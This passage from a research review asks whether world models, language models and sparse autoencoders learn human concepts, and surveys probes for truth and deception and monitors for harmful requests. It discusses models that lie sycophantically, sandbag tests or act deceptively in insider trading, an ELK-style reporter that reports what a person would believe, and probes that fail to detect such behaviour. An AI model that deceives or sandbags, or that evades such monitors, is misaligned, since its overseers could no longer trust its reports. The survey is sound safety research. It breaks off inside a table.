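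Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, demonstrate the problem in a task with two balls. One bounces around by itself, and the agent has to steer the other to a target without the two balls colliding. Distance between LeWM's latents had a correlation of 0.40 with the difference in the bouncing ball's position, but almost exactly zero with the difference in the controlled ball's position. The latents were spread out enough to satisfy LeJEPA's extra loss, but that spread tracked the bouncing ball instead of the one the agent controls. The correlations don't distinguish between latents that leave out the controlled ball and latents that give it too little weight. Either would defeat a planner that relies on latent distance, and training the latents to predict the objects' positions fixed the problem.

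The same weakness appears in more realistic tasks. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the image and never block the view of the task. They trained LeWM on images with the rectangles, so it had the chance to learn to ignore them. Their method, CF-JEPA, splits the latent into two parts. One is trained to predict the robot's actions, the other is penalised for containing information about them, and the planner uses only the first.

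| Task | LeWM, clean | LeWM, rectangles | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin arm | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Moving between two rooms | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moving a cube | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

On the reaching task, LeWM's latents went from varying along about 48 directions to about 2, and a decoder trained on them afterwards could no longer draw the arm. Predicting actions without dividing the latent preserved performance on the block task (0.86) but not on the reaching task (0.10), perhaps because the arm covers so few pixels. CF-JEPA was more robust but did worse than LeWM on two of the clean tasks. The cube task is less informative, because success didn't change even when Byrd and colleagues blocked the camera's view of the scene.

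*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used harder distractors, up to eight moving objects that look like the target. With eight distractors, planners that learn by latent prediction kept only 42.0% of the success rate they had without distractors, even after training with eight. The paper's own model, ConfigWM, kept 83.8%. Its encoder receives a description of the target in words and learns to match its features to those of the same scene without the distractors. When the description was of a different object, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, barely above the 29.1% of a random policy.

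In these tests, probes predicted planning success well, with an average correlation of 0.89 across models and distractor levels. This appears to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues because their models all contained the task variables to about the same degree. With distractors, many of the latents in these tests lost those variables, and no distance measure can make up for that loss.

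Neither distractor study includes a planner trained by reconstruction, so they do not show which objective works better with moving distractors. Dreamer, which reconstructs images, also performed poorly when its backgrounds changed. Both kinds of model seem to need an outside signal about what matters, and either the robot's own actions or a description of the target works here.

Like TaskSense's action loss, those signals leave out bystanders. ConfigWM is trained to remove whatever the description does not mention. CF-JEPA assumes that things the robot cannot control never affect the things it can control, and Byrd and colleagues say the model would need to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot. That person's position might still be readable from the part of the latent that the planner ignores.

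## Language models: does predicting human text yield human concepts?

A robot's camera records a person working nearby only as a patch of moving pixels, but people write constantly about who is hurt, who lied and what was unfair. Text is therefore the strongest case for the idea that a model can pick up human concepts just by learning to predict. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

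−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Like a reconstruction loss, next-token prediction adds up errors over the whole input and needs no labels. It gives every token the same weight, whether the token is a comma or the word "not". A property that affects few tokens barely changes the average error, which is why next-token prediction left out the hidden coefficient in Vakalis's experiment.

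Unlike an autoencoder, though, a language model is trained to infer missing text rather than copy its input. Masked autoencoders, too, seem to get most of their benefit from inferring what is missing. Text is also far more selective than pixels, because a writer has already decided what is worth mentioning.

Suppose a 1,000-token account of an operation reveals halfway through whether the patient lived, and both outcomes seemed equally likely. Predicting that word correctly would reduce the loss by 0.69 nats. If the average loss is 2 nats per token, this is about 0.03% of the total. But the outcome also affects much of what follows, such as whether the family plans a funeral or a trip home, so a model that keeps track of it reduces its loss a little on many later tokens. In a photograph of the patient in bed, the same fact might change hardly any pixels.

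Writers also make mistakes, and the loss rewards a model for predicting those too.

### What a pointer has to point to

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why data about people's judgements may not be enough to learn their values. Imagine an AI system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't reveal it, so the person ranks this world as highly as an otherwise identical world without the genocide. But they give low rankings to a few worlds with mass graves in the news. A system that optimises these rankings would learn to keep killings out of the news.

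Asking people to rank the system's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they cannot foresee all the consequences and may lack the concepts to understand them. People's behaviour is also an incomplete guide to what they value. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so we cannot infer from those choices how much they care.

Wentworth traces these failures to the fact that people care about variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, friends and happiness, which they infer and never observe directly. They want their friends to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. Some of these variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing real. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the variables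 in a person's model, and to define "correspond". A probe, which maps a model's latent to a human concept, is a crude attempt at such a function.

### Why a good predictor might learn the concepts anyway

Wentworth is more hopeful in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict their behaviour, so it would have to contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know where to look. Trees would be similarly hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real networks trained for prediction often represent "tree" simply, with one neuron or direction in their activations.

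Wentworth argues that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that still matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone across a field. A network that cannot track every detail therefore benefits from using such summaries. The argument seems to fit text particularly well, because a sentence about a tree is already a summary for readers who may never see it.

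Wentworth estimates a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will develop a simple representation of human values. Developers would then train the system on feedback about what people want. This feedback is a proxy for human values, but if the system already has a convenient representation of those values, using it may be the easiest way to predict the feedback. For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to fit human values but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produced it. Wentworth isn't sure that any data meet both conditions. He gives this second step a 10–20% chance of success, and the whole path about 10%.

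These numbers are personal guesses, but even in the optimistic argument, most of the doubt is about the second step, where training has to select the right concept from those the system has already learned.

### An honest answer or a human answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how that selection could go wrong, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One network predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the network must in some way represent the tampering.

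The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

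Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce the human simulator, not that it necessarily would. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Simple fixes tend to fail this test. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible.

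The worry seems more serious for language models, because they are first trained to predict what a person would write. Representing common misconceptions as well as facts helps them do this.

### Searching for truth without labels

Truth is a convenient test case because many questions have clear answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches for truth in a model's activations without using any human answers. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", exactly one of which is true. The researchers record the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the final word.

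A linear probe turns the activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, and pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Both terms are needed, because a probe could satisfy the first alone by always outputting 0.5, and the second alone by labelling both the statement and its negation false.

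| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have opposite answers and the same loss, so CCS can separate the questions into two groups but can't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose that, in principle, doesn't need labels.

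Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards "yes" or "no", were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS probes also often worked on datasets quite unlike the one they were trained on.

In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS changed little (82.1% before and 83.8% after). Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the cause may have been the unfamiliar prefix rather than the wrong answers. This weakens the test as evidence that CCS can recover the truth when a model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues did not test deliberate lying.

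They also tested a simpler method, which took the difference between the activations for each pair and kept only the top principal component, with no consistency requirement. It scored 70.1%, almost as well as CCS. CCS may therefore have worked because truth happened to be the direction of greatest variance in these differences. A linear autoencoder also selects the directions of greatest variance.

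### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent, because h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0, and perfectly confident, because one of its two probabilities is always 0. Its loss is zero whatever h is. A second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. Under a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss and sorts them that way.

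The theorems don't show whether a linear probe can represent these alternatives, or whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The first used film reviews, with the labels "positive" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no". They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the examples and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis and clustering, separated the examples by the added word instead. CCS did the same in many runs, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

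As a more realistic distraction, they inserted a sentence giving a character called Alice an opinion, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice's opinion was repeated emphatically. The researchers also point out that the probe may have detected only whether the label at the end matched the word Alice had used, rather than a belief.

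In a third experiment, the prompt stated that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never gave her opinion on the example in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics, but the two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answers. There is therefore weaker evidence that these methods find a character's beliefs than that they find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference, the final word, but that the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

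More logical constraints might rule out bananas and sheds. Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would rule out other people's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the truth. A model predicting internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

Probes trained on the correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The review's sentiment was still in the activations, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over Alice's opinion.

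### Probes trained on labelled examples

More recent work mostly uses labeled data and tests whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects another. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Probes for one kind usually worked on the others but mostly failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama and tested it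 on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The table compares these probes with ones trained on the same kind of data as the test data.

| Test | Study | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic lying | Ying and colleagues | about 0.55 | above 0.95 |
| Sandbagging | Yoo and Skapars | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Insider trading (report) | Yoo and Skapars | 0.706 | above 0.93 |
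| Insider trading (confirmation) | Yoo and Skapars | 0.874 | above 0.93 |

The last column suggests that the activations contain the needed information and that the transferred probes use the wrong direction. However, a probe can score well by detecting wording that correlates with the label. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the text alone to measure how much of several published results wording could explain. On two datasets of statements comparing numbers, these classifiers were 97–99% accurate, so a high probe score there shows very little. Wording also largely explained the results of probes that appeared to detect a chatbot user's age, gender and education.

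But wording could not explain why probes transfer between datasets of true and false statements. When Garg trained the wording classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, while published probes tested the same way were right 97%. This is good evidence that language models represent something close to literal truth.

Yoo and Skapars provide similar evidence for deception. They used sandbagging examples to choose about 14 principal components of the activations, but fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. The probe's score on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. Choosing the same number of components by variance did far worse on the two harder tests, so variance was again a poor guide to which components were useful.

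They also tried to choose components without examples from the new setting. A language model described each component from the texts that activated it most and least, then rated how well the contrast should generalise. This raised the score to 0.881 on insider trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Plain-language descriptions can apparently help to find a pointer, though not reliably.

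Results on ordinary test data can hide all of this. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, and three of their five designs scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind. The best score was 0.992 on new scenarios built like the training data, where honest and deceptive answers use identical words and only the context differs, but 0.706 on role-plays where the answers differ. A probe for high-stakes conversations, a concept closer to something people value, scored 0.993 on synthetic prompts but 0.774 on real conversations.

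Model size may account for some of these failures. An earlier deception probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.964 on the same role-plays. These Llama models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best, so newer models might give better results. But probes for other kinds of truth missed sycophantic lying in the same 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not solve the problem.

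### When the concept itself is missing

Sometimes a language model has no usable representation of a human concept. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for deceptive arguments performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The probes were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% accurate on versions trained for reasoning.

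The concept can also be missing from one part of a model and present in another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In early layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, these probes were nearly perfect on similar statements but almost exactly backwards on statements containing "not". They apparently detected something like whether the city and country matched, without accounting for the negation. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both kinds of statement. Truth became readable only in later layers for statements that required arithmetic or counting to check, and probes trained on simple facts transferred less well to them.

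### Is the missing piece the concept or the pointer?

In reasonably large models, the main thing missing for literal truth and familiar kinds of lying seems to be a pointer to the concept. Training with labels recovers the right answer where unsupervised methods find Alice's opinion, and choosing the right components restores much of the performance of a failed deception probe. This supports the first step of Wentworth's optimistic argument, at least for truth, but gives little reason to be confident in the second.

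A language model may have no single concept of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of truth and lying they studied, it worked well on each one. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside many specialised ones. But pushing a model's activations along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing them along most of the specialised directions strengthened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised ones, with no role of its own in producing answers. A monitor can still use a blend to detect lies, but it might miss new kinds.

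Further training can also change how a model represents truth. A probe trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 after its developers trained it as a chatbot. Developers may therefore need to recheck a pointer after every round of training.

People also decide, in part, what counts as a lie. In one of Ying and colleagues' tests, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements break the user's expectations and count as lies. Probes trained on ordinary truth did badly, but even a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have got every example wrong.

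The harder problem from Christiano and colleagues remains open. Researchers wrote or checked the labels in these tests, so a probe for what is true and a probe for what an informed person would believe would score about the same. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where the people supplying the labels are confidently wrong and the model has the information to correct them. This would be harder to do for most things people value than for truth. If people disagree about whether an action was cruel, a probe trained on one group's labels has found that group's concept, and no accuracy score can show whether that concept is the right one.

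## Sparse autoencoders: detecting harmful requests and other known concepts

Probes for truth and deception need labelled examples, and a probe trained on one kind of lie often misses another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to avoid these problems, because they split a language model's activations into thousands of features without labels. If one of those features matched a concept such as "the user wants help with something harmful", a monitor could track that feature, and it might keep working on unfamiliar requests.

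SAEs, though, learn by reconstructing another network's activations. These activations are much closer to human concepts than pixels are, but the loss still depends most on whatever makes up most of the input.

### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, computes a list x of 2,304 activations for each token at each layer. Many researchers believe that such models represent far more concepts than the list has entries. On this view, called superposition, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, the directions overlap, and only a few concepts are active at once.

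An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns x into a code z, often 16 to 64 times longer than x and mostly zeros. The decoder then builds the copy

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

where b is a constant and each d is a learned direction of length 1. The set of directions is the dictionary. SAE researchers use the word "latent" for each single number in the code, not for the whole list. Because the code is longer than the input, its length is not the bottleneck. The bottleneck is a limit on how many latents can be active at once.

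The classic version sets that limit with a penalty. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents, which are never negative, and λ sets the price of using them. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents for each token, set the rest to zero, and minimise the squared error alone. A third type, JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold below which it counts as zero.

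### What a rare concept is worth

Suppose a concept accounts for 1% of an activation's squared size whenever it is active, and it is active on 1 token in 100,000. If all activations are about equally large, the concept makes up 0.01 × 0.00001, or one ten-millionth, of their total squared size. A concept of the same strength that is active on 1 token in 10 makes up a thousandth, ten thousand times more. In a training run of 500 million tokens, the rare concept would still appear 5,000 times, giving the SAE plenty of examples, but learning it would barely lower the average error.

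The sparsity penalty adds a second hurdle. Suppose the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and its strength is a. Giving it a latent with value z reduces the squared error from a² to (a − z)² but adds λz to the penalty. The best value of z is a − λ/2. If the concept is active on a fraction p of tokens, the average saving is then

p (a − λ/2)²

A concept weaker than λ/2 gets no latent, however common it is. Representing a stronger concept always reduces the loss at least slightly, so a large enough SAE with perfect training would include it even if it were rare. Rarity matters when there are more concepts than latents, or when training ends before the small reductions in loss from rare concepts have had much effect. Low-variance features in an ordinary autoencoder can be missed for the same reasons.

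In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known directions, using artificial activations built from 3,200 directions with about 20 active at a time. The most common direction was active on roughly 1 example in 16 and the rarest on 1 in 300,000. They trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one type, TopK, recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

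When every artificial direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. The way an SAE enforces sparsity can therefore matter as much as how often a concept appears. Unlike real concepts, the artificial directions were independent of each other.

### Splitting and absorption

Even when an SAE learns a concept, it may split that concept across several latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes feature splitting, in which a larger and sparser SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. The larger SAE might have separate latents for weapons, fraud and malware instead of one for harmful requests. Each narrow latent fits its own examples more closely, which lowers the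 reconstruction error. With an unlimited dictionary, every data point could have its own direction.

In feature absorption, the SAE keeps a general latent, but that latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its concept. Suppose "harmful" is a direction u and "about weapons" is a direction v at right angles to it. A request for help building a bomb has both, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ when it reconstructs this activation. A single latent with direction (u + v)/√2 and value √2 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If every weapons request in the data is harmful, the second arrangement has the lower loss. The weapons latent then also represents harm, and the general "harmful" latent stays at zero on these requests.

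An engineer who tested the "harmful" latent only on fraud and malware would conclude that it worked, but a monitor that relied on it would miss requests about weapons. A probe that combines several latents can detect those requests if its labelled examples include weapons.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to pick up the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns, and therefore to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation.

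The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are text meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also placed harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

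The out-of-distribution test used other collections of requests, along with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and finding synonyms). The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the out-of-distribution test set had 3,850. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The table gives AUROC scores for linear probes on the original activations and on the SAE's copies of them. The researchers reported the copies' results as drops from the original scores, so the last two rows are the original scores minus those drops.

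| Input to the linear probe | Training | Validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Copy from the standard SAE | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Copy from an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

On unfamiliar requests, the probe on the original activations ranked a harmless request above a harmful one about once in 1,000 pairs. With the standard SAE's copies, this happened about once in 20 pairs.

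Probes on the latents themselves also did worse than the plain linear probe. A probe that used the single best latent could not fit even the training set properly. A probe that used about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed about half of the gap. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do worse than the linear probe on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data.

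The results for the copies are the most informative about reconstruction, because that probe could use every direction in the copy, so its errors did not come from choosing too few latents. The SAE seems to have dropped or distorted information that helps with unfamiliar requests. This hardly affected the probe on familiar requests, presumably because other clues were enough.

Rarity is a plausible cause, because the standard SAE learned from general text, not chatbot conversations. The improvement from chat data supports this explanation. However, Smith and colleagues also added the probe's own training prompts to the chat data, and this made no significant difference. Either rarity was not the main problem or a short fine-tuning run could not correct it.

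The SAE also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### What the harmful-intent result can show

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones.

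Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the results test a claim about classifiers more than one about SAEs. He said that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than a probe on the full activations. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a gap this large suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection seems right about the probes on a few latents. It is weaker against the results for the copies, because that probe was not restricted to a few latents.

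A commenter in the same thread suggested instead that the SAE may have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the labelers' concept. The SAE would then describe the model correctly but be a poor guide to what people mean by harm. The linear probe's success shows only that some direction in the activations matches the human labels, and that direction may combine many things the model represents separately.

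This result and several outside studies led the DeepMind team to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team still thought SAEs could be useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, where there are no labels for training a probe.

### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Because a single task might suit SAEs badly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Some were about plain facts, such as whether a place is in Italy, and others were harder, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. A few were closer to human values, such as those on toxic comments, hate speech and moral judgements.

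For each task, the researchers found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. In most comparisons, they selected whichever method did best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test score.

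With up to 1,024 balanced, correctly labelled training examples, the engineer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. This result was unsurprising, because an SAE loses some information and an ordinary probe does well with plenty of good data. The researchers thought SAEs would have an advantage in harder conditions.

| Condition | How they created it | Result for SAE probes |
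|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no average improvement |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | worse on average than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test data | often worse than logistic regression |

For label noise and covariate shift, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the imaginary engineer could not have relied on validation data. The altered test data included translated text, misspelled or changed names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for scarce data, imbalance and label noise.

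An SAE latent can seem to match a concept but fail to detect it in another language. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", did not indicate this limitation.

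An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% when the competing probes could use only the last token. The rate fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also combine information from the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage came from limiting them to the last token.

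*Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most evaluations underrate SAEs because they use clean labels and little distribution shift. That is a reasonable complaint about many benchmarks, but both of these studies tested distribution shift, and one deliberately corrupted the labels. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* raised a better objection, which is that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task. A concept may have a clean latent at another layer, and an ordinary probe can compensate for a poor choice of layer by combining many weak signals.

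One result does favour SAEs. On CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE latent often disagreed with labels that were wrong. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority vote more often than a linear probe trained on the labels did. Over all the sentences, the latent was about as accurate as the probe, so it must have done worse where the labels were right.

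The CoLA latent is only one example, and the judges were language models, but it suggests that a feature learned without labels may be less likely to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. That would help with the problem Christiano and colleagues describe of separating an honest answer from the answer a person would give.

### Better reconstruction, unchanged probes

SAEs have become better at reconstruction without clearly becoming better probes for human concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Reconstruction at a given sparsity improved over that period, but probe scores showed only a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks, and call for SAEs trained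 with other losses.

A more recent design improved reconstruction much further. Most SAE encoders apply a fixed rule to decide which latents are active. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaced that rule with a ratio of two polynomials with learned coefficients, which adds only 20 parameters. In one comparison on the small language model Pythia-160m, this cut the reconstruction error of a classic SAE by 75% with the same number of active latents. But on eight probing tasks with the same model, accuracy was 93.71% for the new design and 93.69% for the old.

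The extra detail in the more accurate reconstructions may be unrelated to the concepts in those tasks, or the old SAE may already have kept nearly everything relevant, leaving no room for improvement. The probe used the whole dictionary, so it did not test whether a few latents captured each concept. Yin and colleagues intended it only as a check that the new design had not damaged the features. DeepMind's SAE also lost almost nothing on familiar data, so an out-of-distribution test would be much more informative.

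### Random directions and unreliable benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much SAE scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. One had a dictionary fixed at random values, and another had an encoder fixed at random values. In the third, each dictionary direction could change during training but had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

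Some of these versions scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs. At detecting a concept from a single latent, they scored 0.69 and a trained SAE scored 0.72, while guessing scores 0.50. On how well a language model could describe what each latent responds to, they scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any common concept by chance.

The random baselines are still partly trained. Even if a direction keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, training can move 36% of its squared length into a new direction. An SAE with a random dictionary still learns its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a probe depends on those activations. The random encoder is therefore the fairest baseline for probing. In a comparison with 225 active latents, it scored 0.65, against 0.70 for the trained SAE. Training does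 seem to improve the latents, but by less than the usual scores imply.

The benchmarks are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated each test in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, on the same SAE with different random seeds. On the single-latent probing test, which uses five datasets, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 for a single comparison to be reliable, which is more than the difference between 0.69 and 0.72.

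Two other SAEBench tests were worse. One of them trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends using neither. The most reliable test used the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but it was still poor at distinguishing variants of a single design.

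Bad benchmarks could hide real progress from one SAE to the next, which weakens the argument that better reconstruction hasn't helped. They explain much less of the gap between SAEs and ordinary probes. That gap appeared both in an average over 113 tasks and in a separate test by DeepMind.

### Training on the model's output

The most direct way to test whether the objective is at fault is to change it. Braun and colleagues put the SAE's copy in place of the original activations, ran the rest of the language model, and penalised any change in its predictions. If y is the original set of next-token probabilities and ŷ the new one, the loss is

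KL[ŷ ‖ y] + φ‖z‖₁

where φ is the sparsity price. The language model itself stays fixed. A direction that has no effect on the output is worth nothing to this "end-to-end" SAE, however large it is. Another version also has to match the activations in later layers, to discourage the SAE from producing the same output by a different route.

The table compares three SAEs for GPT-2 small that disturb the model's predictions by similar amounts.

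| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
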